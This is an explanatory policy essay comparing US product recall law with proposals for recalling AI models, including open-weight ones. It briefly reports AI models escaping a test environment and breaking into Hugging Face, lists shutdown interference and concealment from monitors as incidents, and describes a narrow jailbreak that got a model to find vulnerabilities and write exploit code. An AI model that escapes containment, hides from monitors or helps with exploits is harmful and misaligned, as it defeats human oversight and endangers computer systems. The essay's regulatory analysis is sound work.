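# Product recall as a model for regulating AI, and the problem of open weights

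## How US agencies recall drugs, consumer products and cars

In a product recall, a firm that has supplied dangerous goods tells the people who have them, and then repairs the goods, replaces them, takes them back or makes them unusable. In the United States, several federal agencies oversee recalls, each for its own class of goods, and can order some recalls themselves. Lawyers and policy researchers have asked whether government should have a comparable power over artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Andrew Tutt's 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms" is a well-known early proposal. How well the comparison works depends a good deal on the form in which a developer releases a model.

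Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, typically has billions of them, stored in files that people can copy like any others. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or contracts for, and users reach it over the internet. ChatGPT works this way. The weights stay on those computers, so the developer can change the model or switch it off for every user at once.

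An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download, copy, run and change. A downloaded copy works without further contact with the developer.

Withdrawal and recall are different, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A firm withdraws a product when it stops supplying it, and recalls a product when it reaches the units already supplied so that it can repair, replace, take back or disable them. A pharmacy that clears a contaminated cough syrup from its shelves has withdrawn it, but the bottles its customers have at home are as dangerous as before. In a recall, the firm must provide owners with a remedy, which may be a repair, a replacement, a refund or, for software, an update.

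### The Food and Drug Administration

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall depends on the product. The Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (2010) listed four kinds of products that the agency could order recalled: infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco products. It could only request recalls of other products, including drugs. Congress extended the power to other food in January 2011 and to controlled substances, such as opioids, in 2018, but the FDA still cannot order recalls of most drugs. According to the consumer site Drugwatch, Representative Rosa DeLauro reintroduced a bill in January 2020 to close this gap. The bill did not become law.

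The FDA, which people hold up as the model of strong regulation, controls drugs mainly through pre-market approval, which means a firm may not sell a drug until the agency has accepted evidence that it is safe. If a drug maker refuses a recall request, the FDA can warn the public, ask a court to seize stock or forbid sales, or revoke the approval. Revoking approval is a withdrawal in the sense above, because it ends lawful supply but does not retrieve pills already sold.

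The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* describes the full legal procedure for food. The FDA can act when there is a "reasonable probability" that a food is adulterated or breaks the rules on allergen labelling, and that it will cause serious harm to health or death in people or animals. The agency must first give the responsible firm an opportunity to stop distribution and recall the food voluntarily. If the firm does not do so in the time and manner the FDA has set, the agency may order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to tell others in the supply chain to stop too. The firm can then ask for an informal hearing, which must be held within two days of the order. Once the firm has had that opportunity, the FDA can amend the order to require a recall, with a timetable, progress reports and notice to consumers. PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §350l*, a summary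 of the statute, adds that only the FDA's Commissioner may order or cancel such a recall. A firm that defies the order breaks the law and risks civil fines.

The FDA rarely uses its power to order food recalls. By November 2018, nearly eight years after Congress granted the power, the agency had issued one mandatory food recall order, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *To Recall or Not to Recall* (2018). It issued that order in April 2018 for products containing powdered kratom, a plant sold as a supplement, after several turned out to contain salmonella. In fiscal year 2024, the agency took no reportable mandatory recall action on food.

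The FDA's recall manual has a separate procedure for medical devices, under section 518(e) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The standard is again a reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death. The agency orders the firm to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it, offers a hearing within ten days, and can then require a recall. A recall can consist of correcting the device on site, and the FDA gives the example of an MRI machine too large to remove from a hospital.

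Medical device law already covers a good deal of AI software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts over 1,250 AI-enabled devices with FDA marketing authorisation by early 2025, 76 percent of them in radiology. Most are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess, and none is generative. These products are already subject to federal recall power because of their medical use, not because of the model itself.

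### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees goods that people use at home, at school and in recreation, from toys to treadmills. Its governing law, the Consumer Product Safety Act, excludes goods that have their own regulators, such as cars, food, drugs and medical devices. The usual ground for a recall is a "substantial product hazard". A product poses one if it breaches a safety rule or has a defect, and the breach or defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Whether a defect creates such a risk can depend on its pattern, the number of units sold, the severity of the risk or other factors. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report such a defect to the Commission, whose regulations set a deadline of 24 hours after a company obtains the relevant information.

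In nearly all cases the firm and the Commission's staff then agree on a recall. If the firm refuses, the Commission must hold a formal hearing before it can order the firm to notify the public and offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. The Commission chooses the remedy it judges to be in the public interest. Such a case can take years, but meanwhile the Commission can issue a public warning, and if the hazard is imminent it can go straight to a federal court. A firm that knowingly disobeys a final order is liable for civil penalties.

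The Act defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that a firm makes or distributes for consumers to use, and it does not mention software. A program inside a thermostat or a treadmill falls within that definition as part of the device it controls, but a program that people buy or use on its own is much harder to call an article. The Act also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so a chatbot that helped a fraudster empty bank accounts would not pose such a risk even if it were an article.

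### The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the most elaborate of these systems. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a recall requires either a defect related to motor vehicle safety or a failure to meet a federal safety standard. A maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government, owners, purchasers and dealers. NHTSA, acting for the Secretary of Transportation, can also investigate, publish an initial decision, and hear arguments from the maker and other interested parties. If it finally decides that the defect exists, it must order the maker to notify owners and fix the defect.

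Under the remedy section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the maker must remedy the defect at no charge to the owner. It may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price, and 60 days without an adequate repair is evidence of failure. The remedy no longer has to be free if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice. The same section bars dealers from delivering a new vehicle under recall to a buyer until the defect is fixed. Rental companies must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of receiving notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their cars.

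A maker that disagrees with an order can challenge it in federal court. The U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce* lets the Secretary require the maker, while the case is pending, to send owners a provisional notice that the government has found a defect and that the maker disputes the finding.

Few disputes go that far. Makers typically start recalls themselves, partly to avoid fines, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*. A recall is called "voluntary" when the agency did not have to order it, but once a maker concludes that its cars have a safety defect, the law requires it to notify owners and fix the cars. NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*.

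### A software recall from start to finish

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, operates driverless taxis. Its December 2025 recall over school buses is unusually well documented, from the faulty update to a continuing dispute over whether the repair worked.

Drivers in Texas and every other state must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case,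 on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated the affected fleet at 2,000 vehicles. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

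By then every car had the new software, but there was still no recall. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school pick-up and drop-off times. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Since the rollout lasted until 17 November, some of those five may have involved cars still on the old version. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, forwarded the district's concerns to Waymo and asked whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct one, and the company filed the report on 10 December. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described the recall as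 voluntary in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify. It finished the physical work three weeks before it began the paperwork. The filing added a public description of the defect and a stated remedy, which NHTSA could use to judge how the fleet performed later.

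On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. Its software sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), records no crash. The cause looks different from the one in the recall report, though the risk to a child crossing the road is similar. In the autumn the software had overridden a correct decision to wait, whereas in January it waited and a person gave it the wrong answer.

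On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a completed recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). These statements could both be true if the failures clustered in the first months after the update.

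Two later Waymo recalls show that a remedy can include restricting where and when cars drive. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving where and when there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles; the final remedy was still in development when the report was filed. After several cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo restricted freeway driving and then sent a software fix between 16 and 29 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 3,871 vehicles in that recall.

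A maker can also use this method on cars it doesn't own. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, most of them owned by customers, over how its Autopilot driver-assistance system kept drivers attentive. Tesla sent the remedy as a remote update, and the following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. In a software recall, the maker usually sends the repair through a channel it has controlled since the car was sold, and the car doesn't go back to the factory.

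### What every recall needs

All of these procedures depend on an agreed idea of what counts as a defect, a responsible firm, a way to reach the products, and a remedy that works.

It was easy to agree that there was a defect in the school-bus case because traffic law already specified what a driver must do. There was still room for argument. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and Peña's statement cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. In the January incident, six vehicles in all passed the bus. But under the recall statute, a good average safety record doesn't excuse a defect. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption only on the ground that the particular defect is inconsequential to safety.

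Each statute also specifies who is responsible for the product. For vehicles, it is the manufacturer. For food, it is the person who registers the facility that makes, packs or holds the food. For consumer products, the CPSC can issue orders to a manufacturer, distributor or retailer. Responsibility was easy to assign in Waymo's case because the company developed, owned and operated the system.

Ordinary car recalls usually leave some cars unrepaired, whereas Waymo reached all 3,067 of its vehicles in 12 days. Makers find owners through state registration records, and NHTSA can order further notices when too few cars come in, but the owner still has to bring the car to a workshop. The agency tracks the completion rate, the share of affected vehicles or items that have received the remedy. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, which gives each recall's rate after eight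 quarterly reports, has entries as low as 10.4 percent and as high as 100 percent. The best recent guide to a typical rate is a report by Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services to car dealers. Recall Masters found that repairs stall in the long run at between 75 and 87 percent, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026), so roughly one recalled car in five or six is never repaired. First-year rates have often been well below 70 percent, though many 2025 campaigns passed 90, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*.

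A fast, broad recall still fails if the repair doesn't work, so the vehicle statute requires a manufacturer whose repair is inadequate to replace the car or refund its price. This protects ordinary car buyers but has no effect in a case like Waymo's, where the company would be paying the refund to itself. There, the pressure has to come from the agency's power to hold a hearing and order the manufacturer to take specified action.

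## Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" and later proposals for recalling AI

*An FDA for Algorithms*, published in 2017, proposed a new federal agency that would have to approve certain dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, wrote it in a personal capacity. He was writing more than five years before ChatGPT was released, and had in mind AI that drove cars, traded stocks and screened job applicants. He chose the FDA as his model because he thought people can discover that a complex drug or a learning algorithm works without knowing why it works or what else it will do.

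### From unpredictable algorithms to a federal agency

Tutt's argument starts from how programmers build software. They write an ordinary program's instructions themselves and can go back through them to find an error. A learning algorithm, by contrast, derives its own rules from data. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Its engineers had several possible explanations but no ready way to teach it not to repeat the mistake. Tesla likewise had competing theories about a fatal crash in which a car on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck turning across its path.

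Tutt distinguishes an algorithm's predictability (how easily people can foresee what it will do) from its explainability (how easily they can account for what it did). An algorithm that nobody can predict may be more dangerous than anyone knows, and one that nobody can explain is hard to correct.

Both problems make it difficult to hold anyone responsible. Courts have a workable idea of what makes a driver negligent, but a self-driving car might cause one collision to avoid a worse one, and somebody would have to decide whether that was a fault. If a hiring program discriminates against women, the cause could be a programmer's typo, bias in the training data or chance. Several firms may also have contributed to the product, for instance if one wrote the code and another sold the training data.

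Tutt comes closest to the problem of open weights in this discussion, where he notes that a company can sell an algorithm's code "or even give it away", and that other people can then copy it, modify it and use it in ways its author never imagined. He asks how much responsibility the original developer should bear for harm that follows, but not how anyone would get the code back.

He expected courts to handle all this badly because they act after the harm. Some algorithms might do damage that builds up over years, and others might fail rarely but terribly, so lawsuits and loss of reputation would correct them too slowly. He also thought judicial enforcement was too blunt to keep unsafe algorithms off the market. His main reason for wanting an agency that acts in advance is that careful design and testing could prevent many of the harms.

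The agency would leave most software alone. Tutt offers a possible scale for deciding which algorithms deserve scrutiny:

| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully determined in advance, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, meaning that it has reached or exceeded human intelligence |
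| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself repeatedly |

The scale combines how well people understand an algorithm with how capable it is, and neither measures how dangerous it is. A program that recommends films may be a black box and do no harm. Today's chatbots are at least Type 2. They are also candidates for Type 3, since a machine passes a Turing test if a judge can't tell it from a person in written conversation. Passing is weak evidence of sentience, though.

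Tutt describes three kinds of power the agency might have, from mild to severe. As a standards-setting body, it would classify algorithms and publish standards for their design, performance and the division of liability. As a "soft-touch" regulator, it could make firms disclose how their algorithms work, or have outsiders certify the code to protect trade secrets. As a "hard-edged" regulator, it could restrict how people use an algorithm and, at the extreme, require pre-market approval. For example, it might approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, with legal penalties for using it elsewhere.

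Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car is that, with 95 percent statistical confidence, it must have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, figures he took from US road statistics for 2012. If a car's true rate were exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, its chance of having none in *n* hundred million miles would be e^(−1.13*n*), which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 2.65. A developer would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, and more if there were any. Few could drive that far before launch. The agency would have to accept simulations and other indirect evidence, or let the cars onto the road and watch them, in which case it would need a way to take them off the road again.

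### The article's only recall

Tutt mentions recall only in his history of the FDA, when he discusses Elixir Sulfanilamide, and does not propose a recall power. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to make a foul-tasting antibacterial drug more palatable to children, so it mixed the drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet but deadly poison commonly used as antifreeze. It did not test the mixture for toxicity. As the deaths mounted, the company attempted an informal recall without telling anyone that the medicine was poisonous. More than a hundred people, most of them children, died before the FDA tracked down and destroyed what was left.

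Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale. Tutt takes the case to show that approval has to come first. But it is also evidence that a competent recall can work. The company's attempt failed at least partly because it hid the danger. The FDA could complete the recall because there were a limited number of bottles and destroying them eliminated the danger they posed.

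The other drug disaster Tutt discusses shows that the effect of an approval rule depends on what counts as release. The FDA delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative, for about a year, during which evidence emerged that it caused severe birth defects. But its American manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses, because the 1938 law let doctors give patients unapproved drugs if they described the use as experimental.

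### The case against licensing algorithms

The idea of an FDA for algorithms came back in 2023, when senators discussed licences for powerful AI systems with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed it. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues mainly that a specialised agency makes sense when a problem needs specialised knowledge, but AI is a general-purpose form of computation with uses in every industry. Judging the risks of an algorithm in policing takes different knowledge from judging one in music, and dozens of existing agencies already have the relevant knowledge. An agency for all of AI, it argues, would end up regulating the whole economy.

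R Street also expected the large AI companies to capture such an agency and make it serve their interests. Companies that help write the first rules can make them expensive for rivals, and R Street thought open-source developers would be among those harmed. It added that NHTSA, the FDA and the CPSC can already have unsafe products removed from the market.

Tutt argued that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and that separate agencies could then regulate it differently and fail to share what they learned. He thought existing agencies could keep their own fields while a central one supplied expertise in algorithms, and that an industry would find two agencies harder to capture than one. He conceded that concentrating authority risks capture, but thought the likely alternative was incoherence and inaction. He also rejected the objection that it was too early to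 regulate, because algorithms improve so quickly that "too soon" could turn into "too late" almost at once.

For narrow systems, R Street's argument for relying on existing agencies is stronger than Tutt's for a new one. An FDA reviewer is well placed to judge software that reads X-rays, and NHTSA handled Waymo's school-bus fault without a general AI agency. R Street's argument is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, which is not a car or, usually, a medical device. The CPSC's power over "articles" that injure people also fits it badly. Regulatory capture remains a valid objection in either case, and Tutt does not really answer it, but he judges it the lesser risk.

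### What is the intended use of a general-purpose model?

Tutt wanted developers to show that algorithms were safe and effective "for their intended use", and that the developers had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. A drug's intended use is fairly definite. A company proposes to treat a particular disease with a particular dose, tests the drug on suitable patients and measures whether they get better. A highway cruise-control system can have a similarly definite use.

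A general-purpose model might write a student's essay and repair a company's database. If its developer gave the intended use as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", no trial could cover it. If the developer chose something narrow, such as drafting business letters, almost all uses would fall outside the approval. Regulators could approve each application separately, but that is close to R Street's own position and would leave nobody responsible for judging the underlying model.

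The misuse part of Tutt's test transfers better. A regulator can ask whether a model substantially helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, whatever its developer intended it for. This also shifts the focus from effectiveness, which customers can mostly judge for themselves, to a list of dangerous capabilities that an agency can test for.

The drug analogy also depends on people using the same product the agency approved. Buyers rarely alter a pill's chemistry, but people who download a model can fine-tune it (train the finished model further), which can remove its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks). Approval of the original model would then be little evidence that the altered one is safe.

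### Recalling companion bots

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, has made the fullest case for recall in particular, in a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) is about AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or romantic partner. Some run on specialised services such as Replika, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT have companion features too. She argues that bots with poor safeguards have encouraged users to harm themselves, that companies use flattery and human-like behaviour to make users dependent, and that children who confide in bots may not learn to get on with people.

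Bernstein wants pre-market approval for new AI companions, but treats recall as the more urgent tool because so many are already in use. US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. She proposes that they drop this intended-use test and look at the software's actual effect on health instead.

She argues that a recall power works mainly as a threat. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and she thinks firms cooperate because an agency could compel them. The power would also help companies that want to be careful. A firm that makes its AI companion less addictive loses users to competitors, but a common rule would bind those competitors too.

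The FDA issued only one mandatory food recall order in nearly eight years, which is consistent with this account. But firms may have recalled products because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, so the record does not isolate the effect of the power to order recalls. Carmakers' "voluntary" recalls also reflect their legal duty to act on known safety defects. Bernstein acknowledges that her proposal would need a comparable reporting duty.

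Her other main claim is that proposed "bans" on companion bots for children are really recalls. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would stop companies from offering minors bots that simulate companionship. Bernstein points out that a company could redesign its product and return to the market, just as a drug maker can fix the deficiencies in a rejected application and try again. This works well when a bot lacks safeguards, because the repair is clear, but less well when the concern is children's social development. Bernstein would make companies demonstrate that a bot does not disrupt that development. Since she also says the full consequences may not be visible for years, a recall with this condition could last about as long as a ban.

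A hosted bot is simple to recall, because closing children's accounts both stops the supply of the product and disables it. A company could also change a bot's behaviour with a remote update, as carmakers now do with cars. For foreign companies, Bernstein suggests that Apple and Google remove offending apps from their US stores and that payment processors cut off the companies' income.

None of this would affect weights already downloaded. Someone who runs a companion on an open-weight model needs neither an app store nor a subscription. Removing apps would still make such companions harder for most children to find. That may be enough for Bernstein, who aims to change companies' incentives and does not expect perfect compliance.

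### The EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

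The Act defines these models by their generality, so it does not need them to have an intended use. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. If the provider of such a model offers commitments during the structured dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 does not attach that condition to requests for restriction, withdrawal or recall, which must meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate".

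Article 3 defines withdrawal as a measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. It defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Both definitions cover AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but Article 93 applies the words to *models*. The Act does not separately define the recall of a model, so the Commission would presumably argue by analogy.

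Article 93 has no exemption for open-weight models, so the EU can order a developer to try to recall one. The developer could take down its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies and tell known business users to stop using the model, but it could not disable copies on other people's computers. The Act's definition of recall leaves a further gap because it concerns systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

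### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a model slowed down or shut down. Unlike Tutt's plan, it would leave developers free to release what they like and give the government a way to intervene afterwards.

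The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a new model in its first year because it would have no earnings from the year before. Whether it did would depend largely on whether DHS treated successive versions as the same technology. DHS could also change the definitions by rule.

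Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off particular users or shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill's list of such incidents includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
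- concealment of the system's capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Once DHS had determined that an incident had occurred and consulted the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it could order a proportionate response. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This process would be much faster than a contested CPSC recall, where the hearing comes first. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

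The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The test arguably ended when the models got out, but the model would still have been unreleased.

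The bill has no rule on copies outside the developer's control. Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can take the weights and change whatever they want, though he did not rule out adding them to the alert system later. The bill does tell DHS to consider how companies make weights available when it revises its definitions. DHS could also apparently order a large company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model to shut down that service, but copies downloaded elsewhere would keep working.

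In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

### Proposals to block models before release

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

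Other members of Congress have since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, as they stood in early December, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, much like Tutt's 2017 proposal. The regulator could then block an open-weight model before the public could download it.

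## What happened when released models were pulled

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for every user. Microsoft and Google have also pulled models after release, but they had published the weights, and people kept using copies.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

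Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were hosted and shared an underlying model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive cybersecurity.

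Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including some of its own staff, access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply (Daily Sabah, *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*). The legal basis was export control law, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

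Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on.

The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported that they could get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration held that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

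Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially all new releases.

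Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock something worse, and these tests don't rule that out.

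Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's order gave the company much less process than the recall statutes, which let a firm argue its case. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

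On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he told the company that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). As Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. This was nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

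By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and an older model answers those instead. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models before release;
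- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks;
- commit staff and computing power to joint research;
- work towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic released upgraded versions of both models on 1 September but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The shutdown went much further than the order, which did not stop Americans from using the models. It cut off harmless users along with any attackers, and some of those users were defending computer networks. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. The shutdown also could not undo what the models had already produced, so anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a vulnerability between 9 and 12 June still knew about it.

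### WizardLM-2

In an announcement dated 15 April 2024, a Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia released the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models. Within hours Microsoft deleted the models from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The developers apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduced. They said they had not released a model for months and didn't know the new procedure, so they had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The item was toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or other harmful text. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

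Several people who had already downloaded the files uploaded them again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for customers, had only just launched WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available as an experimental offering and published its own test results, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A copy of the largest version, which alpindale posted on Hugging Face as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still online in July 2026.

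WizardLM-2 may have been no more dangerous than other models of its time. Microsoft had missed a test and withdrew the model before running it. If the model had then done badly, Microsoft could have warned people but not disabled their copies. It would also have had trouble finding everyone who had a copy, because people can download a file without registering as its owner, and some had copied it from each other.

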